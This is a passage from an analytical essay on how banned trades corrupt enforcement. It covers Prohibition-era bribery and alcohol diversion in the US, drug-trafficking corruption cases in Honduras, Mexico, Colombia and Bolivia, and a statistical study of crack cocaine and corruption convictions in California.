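Major Chester Mills, who ran enforcement in New York, described political pressure over hiring in *Collier's Weekly* in 1927. He repeated most of his account to the Commission, and Kenyon summarized it. Mills said a leading political boss demanded control of appointments and told him to agree or get out. Politicians pressed him to hire men with criminal records, including one who had recently shot a man in a speakeasy (an illegal bar) and another who had been carrying burglar's tools. Mills dismissed one agent who had a record, but the service rehired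 the man after Mills had gone and kept him until he was indicted for allegedly conspiring to break the Prohibition law. By his own account, Mills was "kicked up-stairs" to a harmless post.

Mills claimed that politicians had named three-quarters of all agents. He had a grievance, and the figure is probably a guess, but officials of the Civil Service Commission also told the Wickersham Commission of political interference, and said that some of the worst men had the strongest political backing. Other witnesses, whom Kenyon considered well placed to know, judged at least half of the men hired before 1927 unfit for the work.

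Political control also made bribing agents unnecessary. In one district, superiors transferred an agent before an election because his raids were hurting the party and interfering with its fundraising. Elsewhere, political bosses told officers to stop work until after a primary. An honest agent could do little about such interference, which would not appear in the dismissal figures.

### Permits for industrial alcohol

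Even officials who dealt only with legal alcohol had something worth selling. Industry needed alcohol for products such as dyes, fuels and perfumes, and the Prohibition law was meant to guarantee an ample supply for these uses as well as to stop drinking. By 1929, legitimate production was about three times its 1906 level.

The law relied on denaturing, the addition of chemicals that make alcohol unfit to drink. Anyone could buy completely denatured alcohol, but some trades could not use it because the additives would spoil their products. These trades needed a government permit to obtain "specially denatured" alcohol, whose additives a chemist could remove more easily. The Commission found that most diversion, the movement of a permitted good into a forbidden use, involved specially denatured alcohol.

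A bootlegger obtained a permit for a company that supposedly made hair tonic or perfume. The company withdrew alcohol under the permit and sold its product to a "cover house", a front set up to receive it. Chemists then recovered the alcohol, and bootleggers sold it as liquor. The government could inspect the company with the permit, but its power to examine the cover house's books was doubtful, so official records might end at a sale that looked legal.

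According to Kenyon's statement, in about two months of 1927 one administrator seized nineteen railway cars of straight alcohol addressed to nonexistent companies. Kenyon also described a sham chemical company in the same district that held a permit and could produce 80,000 gallons of alcohol a month, enough for 240,000 gallons of bootleg whisky. At $30 a gallon, that whisky would have sold for $7.2 million a month. The company may have produced far less, and the figure is for sales, not profit. But 1% of it is $72,000, more than thirty years' pay for a new agent in 1930.

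Some applicants used respectable men as fronts for gangsters, and lawyers sold their supposed influence over permits. Kenyon heard that some legitimate businesses had been blackmailed with threats to revoke their permits. By the end of 1921 the service had dismissed 100 agents in New York for taking bribes over alcohol permits, according to the Mob Museum. If that figure is right, the city accounted for perhaps a third of all dismissals up to then.

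Honest inspectors also had trouble monitoring distilleries. A government officer called a storekeeper-gauger had to be present whenever a distillery was operating, and the plant had to keep its outlets locked. But modern plants ran so fast that there was little time for the required tests, and estimating their output took more physics and chemistry than most gaugers knew. The Commission considered the producers' honesty a better safeguard. Fewer than thirty companies, with about fifty plants, held the basic permits to make industrial alcohol, so the government could investigate each company carefully. The Commission also wanted to prohibit independent denaturing plants, few of which it considered genuine businesses.

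Revoking a brewery's permit could make enforcement harder. Brewers made near-beer by brewing real beer and removing the alcohol, and inspectors had a right to enter a brewery that held a permit to make it. Once the brewery lost its permit, inspectors needed a search warrant, and they could hardly get the evidence for one without going inside.

Nobody knew how much industrial alcohol bootleggers diverted. For the year to June 1930, the Director of Prohibition estimated 9 million proof gallons and a statistician estimated 15 million. Diversion had peaked around 1926. The Commission attributed the decline after that partly to stricter permits and less political interference, but also to cheaper and better illegal distilling, which left bootleggers with less need for industrial alcohol. The decline is therefore only weak evidence that officials had become more honest.

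### Protection in Philadelphia and Seattle

A brewery or a large still cannot easily move or hide, so its owner needs protection for as long as he stays in business. The conspiracies that investigators uncovered often included producers, distributors, local politicians and police, and involved what the Commission called "lavish payments for protection". Prosecutors indicted 219 people in one of these cases, 156 in another and 102 in a third.

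Organizers of the illegal liquor trade could treat honest enforcement as a business cost. Smugglers profited if one boatload in five got through. Illegal distillers paid their workers' fines, supported the families of those in prison and rehired the men on release. The courts made this easier by using plea bargains to clear their crowded dockets. Over eight-ninths of federal convictions in the year to June 1930 came from guilty pleas. In three congested city districts, only about 4% to 6% of convictions led to any imprisonment.

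Kenyon probably overstated the case when he argued that a speakeasy on a block where policemen constantly pass can stay open only by paying for protection. In many cities the public did not want the law enforced. The Commission reported, for example, that tourist towns let visitors drink freely because local businessmen insisted on it. A policeman who drank at the speakeasy himself might also ignore it without a bribe. An investigator therefore needs evidence of payment to tell bribery from tolerance.

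A grand jury in Philadelphia found in 1928 and 1929 that some policemen were depositing more in the bank than they earned. Bootleggers had accounts running up to $11 million at one bank, whose officers testified that they did not know any of the depositors. For comparison, Congress appropriated $13.8 million for the entire federal Prohibition service, including its narcotics branch, in the 1929 fiscal year. The Commission also reports that the grand jury traced the distribution system from New York to Minnesota and its finances from Philadelphia to Minneapolis.

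Bank records are better evidence than most of what the Commission heard, because they do not depend on a confession from either party to a bribe. However, a policeman's large balance does not show who paid him or for what, and he could have an honest explanation. The records also suggest how much the bankers could have seen if they had wanted to look.

Roy Olmstead, a former police lieutenant, ran a business in Seattle that smuggled liquor from British Columbia. According to the Supreme Court's 1928 ruling on his appeal, Olmstead put in $10,000 and eleven partners put in $1,000 each, and he took half of the profits. The business employed at least fifty people, including salesmen, bookkeepers and a lawyer, and sold $176,000 worth of liquor in a bad month and more than $2 million worth in a year. Federal agents tapped its telephones for months and heard Olmstead deal with members of the Seattle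 police, secure the release of arrested workers, and promise to pay officers. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four.

Olmstead's dealings with the city police did not protect him from federal agents, which fits Bardhan's point about overlapping agencies. But the Commission found that many states left enforcement to the federal government once it had its own agents, and New York repealed its Prohibition law in 1923. A second agency makes bribery more expensive only if it enforces the law.

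### The investigators who caught Capone

Some federal units worked well even in cities where gangs were paying the police. The best known were the tax investigators under Elmer Irey, head of the enforcement branch of the Bureau of Internal Revenue. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that a bootlegger had to pay tax on illegal income and could not refuse to file a return on the ground that it would incriminate him. After that, Irey's men could prosecute the gangster Al Capone without catching him with liquor.

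According to the Mob Museum, a team in Chicago under Frank Wilson went through 1.7 million financial documents and found three ledgers that recorded gambling profits in the suburb of Cicero from 1924 to 1926. Wilson identified Leslie Shumway as the writer of some of the entries and persuaded him to testify to a grand jury in March 1931. A trial jury convicted Capone of tax offences later that year, and the judge sentenced him to up to 11 years in prison.

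Eliot Ness, a Prohibition agent, targeted Capone's breweries in the same period with nine agents he picked for their honesty. Before one early raid he informed the Chicago police, and an officer in Capone's pay warned the gang. Ness had brought reporters to watch, but there was no illegal liquor in the building. After that he told nobody outside the unit his plans. The unit's evidence led to the indictment of 69 people, including Capone, on 5,000 counts, but prosecutors kept these charges in reserve and tried the tax case first.

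Both units were small and did not need the local police. The tax investigators also had an advantage because much of their evidence was already on paper. A corrupt policeman who could ruin a raid with one telephone call could not easily find out which of 1.7 million documents mattered.

However, people remember these units because they succeeded. The Mob Museum gives no dismissal figures for either unit, so there is no way to compare their honesty with that of other agents. Convicting Capone also did not enforce the ban. His gang kept running his rackets while he was in prison and lost its main source of income only with repeal. The units did show that a few well-chosen people could convict the head of a protected business. The Commission seems to have valued this kind of work, since it recommended doubling the number of investigators and special agents but increasing the number of ordinary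 agents by only 60%.

### Liquor corruption before 1920

The liquor trade was already corrupting police before the ban began in 1920, and the Commission described this corruption as widespread. Brewers and wholesalers owned or controlled most saloons, contributed to election campaigns and paid for lawyers when a saloon was about to lose its licence. Many saloon keepers were local political leaders. The Commission thought public resentment of the trade's political influence was one of the main reasons for the ban.

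Corruption can be expected to increase under a ban because illegal sellers can afford much larger bribes. A licensed saloon that bribes a policeman to let it open on Sundays gains one extra day's profit a week, while a speakeasy would lose all its profit if the police closed it. The Commission concluded that corruption after 1920 was more extensive and was "operating in a new and larger field". Kenyon agreed, and pointed to the larger sums involved.

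Neither gave any figures for the years before 1920, and a comparison would be difficult. About 26 states had their own prohibition laws by 1917, so for much of the country the ban began before 1920. The Commission also thought that periods of corruption tend to follow wars, and the First World War had just ended. Dismissals from the Prohibition service can't be compared with earlier figures because the service did not exist before the national ban.

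Better evidence would come from agencies that existed both before and after 1920. The Commission reported that corruption had appeared in federal services previously above suspicion. For example, it mentioned illegal producers protected by a United States marshal or his assistants. This suggests that the ban added to corruption, but the Commission did not say how many such cases there were.

Prohibition may have partly replaced one kind of corruption with another. William Grubb, another member of the Commission, thought one of its two great benefits was that it removed the liquor trade's influence from politics. Brewers' campaign donations had been a largely legal form of capture, and if they stopped while bribes increased, total corruption may have risen less than the criminal cases suggest. But the Commission also described lawyers who arranged protection for bootleggers in return for campaign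 contributions, so much of the influence probably passed from brewers to gangs.

The illegal narcotics trade had enormous profit margins, and narcotics were easier to hide than liquor. Yet the Commission saw no unusual difficulty in enforcing the narcotics laws, because the public firmly supported them. Profit may therefore corrupt enforcers much more easily where the public sees little wrong with the trade. This comparison rests only on an impression, though, because the Commission left narcotics agents out of its tables of dismissals and turnover.

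### The civil service reform of 1927

Congress tried to end political appointment with the Bureau of Prohibition Act of March 1927. *Bureau of Prohibition U.S. Department of Treasury 1927-1930*, a short history by the federal alcohol and firearms agency (ATF), describes the Prohibition service at that time as "failing in its fight against organized crime and corruption". The act made the service a separate bureau and put its field staff under civil service rules. Existing staff had to take an examination to keep their jobs, and 59% of those who took it failed. The bureau did not finish replacing them until the end of 1929.

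That result is good evidence of how the service had recruited, but it doesn't measure how many agents took bribes, because they could pass or fail the examination whether or not they were honest.

Other things improved at about the same time. In the autumn of 1927 the service began giving agents two weeks of training, where before they had received no special training. Turnover in the enforcement branch fell from 38% in 1927 to 23% in 1930, and the Commission reported that prosecutors and judges had more confidence in the agents. Dismissals stayed at 197 in the year to June 1928, then fell to 98 the next year and 85 the year after.

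The fall in dismissals is what one would expect if the reform worked after a year or two, but it has other possible explanations. Superiors may have been slow to catch new recruits who took bribes, or may have looked less hard for corruption. Some dishonest agents probably failed the examination and left without being dismissed for cause, which would lower the count without making any agent more honest. Dismissals had also dropped once before, to 108 in 1926, and risen to 196 the next year.

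The supply of liquor does not suggest much improvement. Good whisky was on sale almost everywhere in 1930 at prices the Commission considered "not extravagant for persons of means", and the Commission thought drinking had been rising steadily after a brief fall in the early 1920s. Liquor could well have remained this available even if federal agents had become less corrupt, because the reform did not cover the state and local police, who far outnumbered them.

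Commission members disagreed about the cause of the corruption. Kenyon largely blamed the choice of agents, which a civil service examination might correct. Henry Anderson thought the early agents' unfitness mattered much less than their position. He wrote that the country had sent 1,000 to 1,500 underpaid men against tens of thousands of lawbreakers who were ready to buy protection at any price, and had to expect "heavy moral casualties". He cited estimates that the illegal trade took in $2 billion to $3 billion a year. One percent of the lower figure would have been $20 million, more than the government spent on the whole Prohibition service in 1930.

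If Anderson was right, better recruits would in time have received the same offers, and many would have accepted them. The drop in dismissals after 1928 fits Kenyon's view somewhat better. But the figures end on 30 June 1930, the day before the service moved to the Department of Justice. At that point, more than half of the field staff had served for less than two and a half years.

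## Court cases and inquiries from drug-producing and transit states

The Wickersham Commission mostly described corruption among agents, policemen and local politicians. In Latin America, prosecutors and congressional investigators have traced drug money higher, to heads of drug enforcement, ministers and presidents.

Traffickers need different things from officials depending partly on what they are doing in a country. *Criminal Politics and Botched Development in Contemporary Latin America* (2024) links the trade's political effects to its phases, such as production, trafficking and money laundering, and to the country's existing institutions. A coca field or a laboratory stays in one place and employs local people, so a producer needs officials to leave a district alone for a long time. *Enduring flows* (Ziosi, 2024) mentions research on Afghanistan, where the opium economy raised rural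 wages and became an important source of credit for households there. An official who tolerated poppies there might have had his neighbours' approval as well as a bribe. In a transit state, a shipment arrives by plane or boat and has to cross the country, so the trafficker needs a safe landing place, open roads and warning of patrols.

Colombia and Bolivia are mainly producers, and Honduras is mainly a transit state. Mexico is both, since it produces marijuana and heroin and is a transit route for Colombian cocaine.

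### What Honduran officials sold to the Cachiros

By US estimates, three-quarters of the cocaine flights that left South America for the United States in 2012 landed first in Honduras. The Cachiros, a family-based transport group, received such shipments and moved them west towards Guatemala for Mexican buyers. Carnegie Council's *The DEA in Honduras* puts the group's worth at nearly $1 billion. According to Cannabis Law Report's *Enablers of cocaine trafficking*, its leaders eventually surrendered to the United States and cooperated with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) because they feared rivals would murder them. The United States then charged Honduran politicians, police officers and businessmen.

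Ziosi, a sociologist at Oxford, used the records of such cases to study how cocaine crosses the country. She collected 48 US court documents from 2015 to 2024, totaling 1,234 pages. She excluded those that did not deal with transit and those about prominent people who had not yet been convicted. That left 35 documents, which she searched for recurring patterns and checked against interviews with five experts.

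Police officers took bribes to escort the group's trucks and tell traffickers which roads were safe. According to InSight Crime's *Honduras Elites and Organized Crime*, parts of the force also worked as guards and assassins for criminal groups, disrupted investigations for a price, and stole drugs to resell.

Fabio Lobo, whose father Porfirio Lobo was president of Honduras from 2010 to 2014, sold his connections. A leader of the Cachiros, a Honduran trafficking group, testified that Lobo met him in the northeastern town of Tocoa with three SUVs, whose drivers wore military uniforms, and escorted a truck of cocaine almost to the Guatemalan border. At a police checkpoint, Lobo had the driver turn on the siren, then lowered the window and talked to the officers while the truck drove past. The witness said he had wanted Lobo in the car in case of trouble with the police. The officers at that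 checkpoint may not have taken any money, or even known what was in the truck.

A congressman from the ranching department of Olancho sold traffickers land and labour. Prosecutors said that in 2012 he helped to arrange a new airstrip near the Nicaraguan border, which took about 75 men to clear and flatten. The next year, the authorities became better at intercepting planes, and members of Mexico's Sinaloa cartel asked him to receive helicopters at his ranches instead. A trafficker agreed to pay him about $900 a kilogram, and he received thousands of kilograms. By then he was a trafficker himself as well as a congressman. An American judge sentenced him to 30 years. His case suggests that tougher enforcement can increase what traffickers will pay for a protected site.

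Another congressman, Tony Hernández, sold information. According to the court documents, traffickers could expect his loads to get through because he had access to police and radar information. This is more valuable than bribing an officer at a checkpoint, which protects a load on only one stretch of road, because it helps with the whole journey. Hernández received a life sentence in 2021, while his brother was president of Honduras.

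Officials shared control of the route with groups such as the Cachiros. Ziosi describes a trafficker who asked the Cachiros for permission before landing a cocaine plane in their territory. Enforcement continued despite the corruption, and the armed forces destroyed as many as 80 clandestine airstrips in 2012, the year the congressman was planning his own airstrip. Ziosi's documents can't show whether the army chose its targets to suit particular traffickers, and she warns that the documents give a partial and US-centred view of the trade.

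### The conviction and pardon of President Hernández

At an American trial in March 2021, a prosecutor called Honduras a "narco-state" and said that traffickers' influence extended to mayors, generals, police chiefs and the president, according to Global Initiative's *Part of the landscape*. The president was Juan Orlando Hernández, who led the Honduran congress from 2010 to 2014 and the country from 2014 to 2022. Honduras extradited him to New York a few months later.

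In 2024 a federal jury convicted Hernández of conspiring to import cocaine into the United States and of related firearms offences, and a judge sentenced him to 45 years in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Pardon of Former Honduran President Convicted of Drug Trafficking* (2025) summarizes the prosecution's case that Hernández and his co-conspirators moved more than 400 tons of cocaine through Honduras between 2004 and 2022. Prosecutors said he used the security forces to help favoured traffickers and extradited some of their rivals in return for campaign contributions and other bribes. BBC's *What is Honduras ex-president accused of and why has Trump pardoned him?* adds that they accused him of taking $1 million for his first presidential campaign from Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, then the leader of the Sinaloa cartel.

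A million dollars is a small amount in a trade of this size. At $900 a kilogram, the Olancho congressman would have earned that much by receiving 1.1 tonnes of cocaine. Hernández allegedly received millions in total, but even that seems low compared with what a presidential candidate could offer in return.

Hernández denied the charges and said he was a victim of political persecution. After his conviction, he wrote that the investigators had not done enough to find "the whole TRUTH". Successive American governments had treated him as a partner against drugs and illegal migration. His defenders can point to his hard line on security and to a fall in the murder rate while he was president. Prosecutors answered that he cooperated on some cases while protecting his allies in others.

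President Trump announced a pardon for Hernández on 28 November 2025, two days before the Honduran presidential election, and formally granted it on 1 December. In the announcement, he also endorsed Nasry Asfura, the candidate of Hernández's party. Trump said that Hernández had been treated "very harshly and unfairly" and later called the case "a Biden setup". His press secretary spoke of "over-prosecution" under President Biden. A week later, the Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had given no evidence for this beyond repeating some of Hernández's complaints about his trial, and that the investigation had spanned several presidencies, including Trump's first, when American courts convicted several of the co-conspirators. According to the BBC, Axios reported that Roger Stone, a long-time adviser, had told Trump that a pardon would energize Hernández's party before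 the vote.

The pardon also led an appeals court to dismiss Hernández's appeal as moot in April 2026 and order the lower court's judgment against him vacated, according to Reuters' *US court dismisses appeal from former Honduran president Hernandez* (2026). Hernández claimed the court had declared him innocent, but El Faro's *After Trump Pardon, Hernández Appeals to Court of Public Opinion* explains that it closed the case only because the pardon left nothing to decide. The jury's verdict is therefore still the only judgment by anyone who heard the evidence, but it has no legal force.

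Hernández still faced charges in Honduras. A court suspended the arrest warrant against him in June 2026, and he flew back in July, according to The Straits Times' *Honduras ex-President Hernandez to return home after Trump pardon* (2026). Prosecutors alleged that officials had diverted about $10.8 million of public money and that his 2013 campaign had received at least $2.3 million of it. Associated Press' *Honduran judge dismisses fraud and money laundering case against former President Hernández* (2026) reports that a judge threw out the case on 1 September. The judge found that Hernández was not responsible for the budget decisions and that nothing proved the money had reached his campaign, according to 刘's Xinhua report *获美方赦免后 洪都拉斯前总统在本国摆脱指控* (2026). Prosecutors could still appeal.

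There is no evidence that anyone bribed an American official to obtain the pardon. The pardon still matters here because extradition had moved these cases to the United States, whose judges Honduran traffickers apparently could not bribe or frighten. Honduran officials now know that an American president can lawfully undo a conviction there without having to prove his reasons. The Congressional Research Service warned that this could make the extradition treaty a weaker deterrent.

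Traffickers also dealt with Hernández's opponents. Gressier (2024) describes a video from 2013 in which a brother of former president Manuel Zelaya met members of the Cachiros to discuss possible campaign payments. Zelaya's wife, Xiomara Castro, was running against Hernández that year and became president in 2022. The discussion does not prove that anyone was paid, but a trafficker has good reason to pay both sides when he does not know who will win.

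### Two heads of drug enforcement in Mexico

Two of the men who led Mexico's fight against drugs have been convicted of working for traffickers. The first was General Jesús Gutiérrez Rebollo, who became head of the federal anti-drug institute in December 1996. Barry McCaffrey, the White House director of drug policy, praised his integrity. In February 1997 the Mexican government arrested the general for protecting Amado Carrillo Fuentes, leader of the Juárez cartel. He had been living in an apartment he could not have afforded on his army pay. Mexican courts sentenced him to more than 30 years in prison. He denied the charges and accused other senior figures of links to traffickers.

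Gutiérrez Rebollo had made his name as a regional commander by arresting important traffickers, many of whom were Carrillo's competitors. An official who serves one cartel can therefore have an excellent arrest record. Arrests and seizures are a poor measure of honesty, especially when they are not broken down by trafficking group.

Genaro García Luna held higher office for much longer. He led the Federal Investigation Agency, which the government had created in 2001 to replace a notoriously corrupt police force, and was secretary of public security from 2006 to 2012. In February 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted him of taking millions of dollars from the Sinaloa cartel. Prosecutors said the cartel got information about investigations and rivals in return, as well as safe passage for its cocaine. In October 2024 a judge sentenced him to more than 38 years in prison. García Luna denied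 the charges, and his lawyers stressed that the main witnesses were traffickers who hoped for shorter sentences.

Neither man was an untrained political appointee like the early Prohibition agents, and García Luna ran an agency that was supposed to be the solution. Both cases therefore favour Henry Anderson's view, in the Wickersham report, that the bribes on offer mattered more than poor recruitment. But these are only two cases, and the men's superiors may have chosen them badly in ways that an examination would not have detected.

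### Campaign money, votes and judges in Colombia

Of Colombia's two main cocaine organizations in the 1980s, the Cali traffickers mostly bribed officials, while Pablo Escobar's Medellín organization was much readier to kill them. *Drugs, Violence, and State-Sponsored Protection Rackets in Mexico and Colombia* (Snyder and Durán Martínez, 2009) has the fullest comparison.

The Cali group financed election campaigns and kept a payroll of more than 2,000 people, including politicians and police officers. It obtained light sentences and influenced laws, including those on confiscating traffickers' property. When Spain returned Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela, one of the group's leaders, to Colombia after two years in detention, a judge and magistrates quickly released him. The authorities later investigated them for the release.

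In 1994 the Cali cartel gave about $6 million to the Colombian presidential campaign of Ernesto Samper, who narrowly won. Andrés Pastrana, the losing candidate, made the allegation public. The investigation, known as *Proceso 8000* after its file number, led to prison for the campaign's treasurer and for its manager, who had become defence minister. Samper said that any drug money had come in behind his back, and no court ever decided what he knew. In 1996 the lower house of Congress voted 111 to 43 to close the case against him, although prosecutors were investigating some of its members over payments from the cartel.

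The traffickers' money did not buy lasting protection. Under pressure from the public and the United States, Samper's government jailed the leaders of the Cali group in 1995. They received light sentences at first, but Colombia extradited them in 2004 and 2005.

Right-wing paramilitary groups took over much of Colombia's drug trade in the late 1990s and offered politicians votes as well as money. They forced people to vote for their allies and killed or drove out competing candidates. In return, they gained control of local governments and temporary protection from prosecution. In 2001 their leaders signed a secret pact at Ralito with four senators, four members of the lower house and five mayors, promising to "refound" the country. Investigators later seized a commander's computer, and its files helped expose the scandal that Colombians call *parapolítica*. Courts convicted more than 50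 current and former members of Congress.

These convictions are stronger evidence than most of what the Wickersham Commission had, because they rest partly on written agreements and computer files. They also show corruption that an audit of bank accounts could have missed, since a politician who won his seat through armed intimidation may not have received any cash.

Traffickers threatened judges as well as offering them money, the combination that Dal Bó and colleagues modelled. Escobar entered Congress in 1982, but other politicians exposed him as a trafficker and had him expelled. Gunmen killed the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, in 1984, and the following year gunmen killed Tulio Manuel Castro Gil, the judge who had charged Escobar with Lara Bonilla's murder. By 1990 the Medellín traffickers had killed about 500 police officers in that city alone.

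Their main aim was to stop extradition to the United States, and in 1991 a new constitution banned it. Escobar surrendered that June on the condition that Colombia would not extradite him. Snyder and Durán Martínez treat the ban as a response to the violence. Many Colombians also opposed extradition on nationalist grounds, so it is hard to say how much the murders contributed to the ban, which lasted only until 1997.

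### Bolivia's 1980 coup

In Bolivia, cocaine traffickers helped to pay for the July 1980 coup, often called the "cocaine coup", in which General Luis García Meza seized power just before Congress was due to confirm a left-wing president. The new interior minister, Colonel Luis Arce Gómez, controlled the police and was a relative of Roberto Suárez, the country's most prominent trafficker.

García Meza lost power in August 1981. The United States had refused to recognize his government, partly because of its links to the drug trade. Bolivia handed Arce Gómez over to American agents in 1989, and a jury in Florida convicted him of cocaine trafficking in 1991. Prosecutors said he had protected traffickers who paid him. In 1993, Bolivia's Supreme Court sentenced García Meza to 30 years in prison for crimes committed under his rule.

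Arce Gómez's conviction supports the claim that the government sold protection, but it does not establish that cocaine caused the coup. Bolivian officers had overthrown many governments before there was much cocaine money, and in 1980 some of them feared prosecution for abuses under an earlier dictatorship. Traffickers may simply have paid for a coup that these officers already wanted.

### When officials can sell credible protection

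Mexico produced and moved large quantities of drugs for decades with relatively little violence, while Colombia in the 1980s was extremely violent. Snyder and Durán Martínez explain the difference by what they call state-sponsored protection rackets, in which officials sell a group immunity and may also enforce the law against its rivals. Besides payment, officials may expect the group to provide information, hand over the occasional culprit and keep violence down.

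An official can sell traffickers protection only if he could otherwise harm their business. Traffickers will not pay a government that is too weak to arrest them, so the most corruptible government in this model is a fairly capable one. The traffickers need enough control over their own men to pay regularly and keep the peace, and both sides need to expect to deal with each other for a long time. The official's territory should also match the group's, because a trafficker who pays a commander in one state gains little if police in the next state arrest him.

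The size of a bribe depends partly on how many officials are selling protection and how many traffickers are buying it. Suppose an official could earn a promotion worth $50,000 by closing down the only trafficker in his district. The trafficker can keep him quiet by paying slightly more than that. Now suppose there are two traffickers, each of whom would lose $2 million if closed down. The official can threaten whichever one pays less, so the bidding may rise towards $2 million. He will therefore want to keep both in business. If one offers him extra money to destroy the other, he has reason to refuse, because the survivor could then cut his payments to just over $50,000.

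Criminal groups would prefer the reverse, where many officials compete to protect a single group. Snyder and Durán Martínez rank the possible arrangements as follows.

| Officials selling protection | Criminal groups | Officials' preference | Criminal groups' preference | Expected violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Many | First | Fourth | Moderate |
| Many | One | Fourth | First | Moderate |
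| One | One | Second | Second | Low |
| Many | Many | Third | Third | High |

When there are many corrupt officials and many trafficking groups, nobody can guarantee protection. A trafficker who has paid one official may still have to pay another or face arrest, and he may have to fight other groups for customers. If he can no longer buy reliable protection, he has more reason to hire gunmen.

They think Mexico moved from the first row of the table to the last. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) controlled every level of government from the 1940s to the 1980s, and federal police could offer protection almost anywhere. Then opposition parties began to win state governorships, starting with Baja California in 1989. The government closed corrupt agencies, dismissed many officials and rotated the rest. In 1996 it divided the federal prosecution service into three zones of scattered states,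 which cut across the traffickers' territories. Traffickers had to bribe more people and often did not know which ones. The Gulf cartel formed its first paramilitary unit in 1997.

Overlapping agencies make bribery more expensive, which Bardhan counted as an advantage, but they may also make violence more attractive. Rotating officials has a similar drawback, since an official who expects to leave soon cannot build a lasting racket and may instead extort as much as he can from each transaction. The Prohibition service, with its high turnover, may have had this problem.

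In Becker and Stigler's theory, long service gives an officer more to lose from dismissal, but in Snyder and Durán Martínez's it also gives him more time to build a profitable relationship with criminals. The fear of dismissal should matter more where his superiors want to catch him. Where they take a share of the money, he must cooperate to keep his post, so long service strengthens the racket.

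The evidence for the Mexican part of the argument is thin. Nobody published figures on drug killings for the 1990s, and overall homicides fell during that decade. Snyder and Durán Martínez therefore looked at whether neighbouring states had similar homicide rates, as they would expect if one central authority was coordinating enforcement. A standard measure of this similarity, which is positive when neighbours are alike, averaged 0.29 from 1981 to 1996 and −0.18 from 1997 to 2003. The change coincides with the reform of 1996, but they call the result tentative. The most stable cluster of high violence before the reform was in the southwest, and they attribute it to political unrest unrelated to drugs.

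In Colombia, the annual homicide rate from 1984 to 1991 averaged 61 per 100,000 in Cali, where traffickers paid the authorities, and 219 in Medellín, where they fought them. Cali's rate rose to 117 in 1993, at the height of its traffickers' war with Escobar. The payments may not explain the whole gap between the cities, which also differed in other ways. For example, Medellín had hundreds of small gangs that traffickers could hire.

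Snyder and Durán Martínez think that no racket lasted long in Colombia because elections were competitive. A politician may win votes by exposing his opponent's drug money, as Pastrana tried to do, and a government that wants to survive the scandal has to arrest people. Under the PRI, politicians in Mexico had little to gain from exposing a rival. Divergentes' *Scholars explain why Nicaragua is a narco-state* reports a similar argument, in which researchers attribute Nicaragua's low rates of violent crime to state control of trafficking.

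Low violence therefore doesn't by itself show that officials are honest. The fall in murders under President Hernández could have come from better policing, or from a protection racket in which he favoured some traffickers and extradited others.

### Unexposed bribes, refusals and weak institutions

These cases are well known because they ended in scandal, but if the theory of protection rackets is right, the most successful arrangements should produce the fewest scandals. Mexico under the PRI might have looked cleaner than Colombia simply because nobody in power had a reason to investigate. American prosecutors' choice of which Hondurans to charge also depended on which traffickers surrendered and whom those traffickers could name.

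Much of the testimony comes from traffickers who knew the trade from the inside but hoped for shorter sentences, which gave them a reason to name important people. The Intercept (2017) describes an informant who told a New York court that he had met a senior Honduran officer whose help he wanted with cocaine shipments. He did not say whether the officer ever helped. The judge told the jury that it could disregard his testimony because he had lied before. Such accounts are more believable if they match bank records, radar logs, intercepted calls or the testimony of witnesses who have not had the chance to agree on a story.

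Officials who refused bribes rarely appear in the records unless, like Lara Bonilla and Castro Gil, they were killed. A police commander who turned down a bribe and heard nothing more about it would have left no trace in a court file, and neither would a candidate who returned a trafficker's money. Without knowing how many officials refused, nobody can work out what share accepted. The number of police officers murdered in Medellín at least suggests that many were still a danger to the traffickers, who would otherwise have had less reason to kill them.

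The effect of drug money is also hard to separate from that of institutions that were already weak. Ziosi notes that Honduran officials helped smugglers under the dictatorship of Tiburcio Carías Andino, which ended in 1949. The big increase in cocaine flights came after the 2009 coup, when the government was busy keeping order and the United States had suspended its anti-drug aid. Pressure on traffickers in Mexico had already begun to push routes south. Traffickers probably moved to Honduras partly because its police were already easy to bribe, so some of the corruption the courts later uncovered would have existed without the cocaine.

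## Statistical studies of illegal revenue and corruption

Court records can show that a trafficker paid an official, but not how honest the official's agency would have been without the drug trade. Profits from a banned trade may corrupt people who would otherwise have enforced the law. They may also go mainly to places where officials already took bribes, as cocaine money probably did in Honduras. *Drug policy and its impact on governance in Eastern and Southern Africa* (Bird, 2021) describes both effects in that region, where criminals use their proceeds to strengthen existing corrupt structures and to create new ones. If the money mostly follows existing corruption, a new ban is less likely to corrupt an honest inspectorate.

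To separate the two effects, a researcher needs a place where illegal income arrived suddenly, for reasons unrelated to its officials. Three economic studies bear on the question, using data from California, Bolivia and American cities under Prohibition.

### Crack cocaine in California

Flamini, Jahanshahi and Mohaddes (2021), in *Illegal Drugs and Public Corruption*, used the spread of crack cocaine across the United States to test whether drugs cause corruption. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this systematically before. By their dating, crack reached California in 1981, before any other state, and they found that public corruption there more than tripled in the first three years.

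In a 2018 working paper, Flamini, Jahanshahi and Mohaddes argue that profits, corruption and law enforcement affect one another. Dealers spend part of their profits on bribes, bribes weaken enforcement, and weaker enforcement raises profits. The effect should be strongest for a product that is cheap to make and that customers keep buying at almost any price. Crack fits because it is made from cocaine powder, baking soda and water, and is highly addictive. They cite estimates that a kilogram of cocaine costs $2,200 in the Colombian interior and about $25,000 wholesale in the United States, and sells for $100,000 to $150,000 on the street as crack.

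The synthetic control method estimates what would have happened in California without crack by using a weighted average of several other states. The researcher chooses the weights so that this average, the "synthetic California", closely matches California before crack arrived. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect of crack. The method is used because other things also changed in California between the years before and after 1981, and no single state is similar enough to serve as a comparison.

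Flamini and colleagues measured corruption by the number of federal corruption convictions in each state from 1976 to 1985. They compared California with a weighted combination of states, chosen from 29 that had not reported cocaine deaths in two consecutive years before 1985. They matched the combination to California on income, population, the share of jobs in government, and convictions in 1976, 1978 and 1980. The best match was 45% Alaska, 31% Ohio and 24% Alabama.

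The conviction figures come from annual reports by the Public Integrity Section of the US Department of Justice. The comparison below applies the working paper's weights to those figures.

| Year | Convictions in California | Convictions in synthetic California |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 11 | 9 |
| 1977 | 10 | 11 |
| 1978 | 6 | 6 |
| 1979 | 15 | 15 |
| 1980 | 12 | 12 |
| 1981 | 18 | 3 |
| 1982 | 12 | 5 |
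| 1983 | 23 | 13 |
| 1984 | 88 | 21 |
| 1985 | 88 | 20 |

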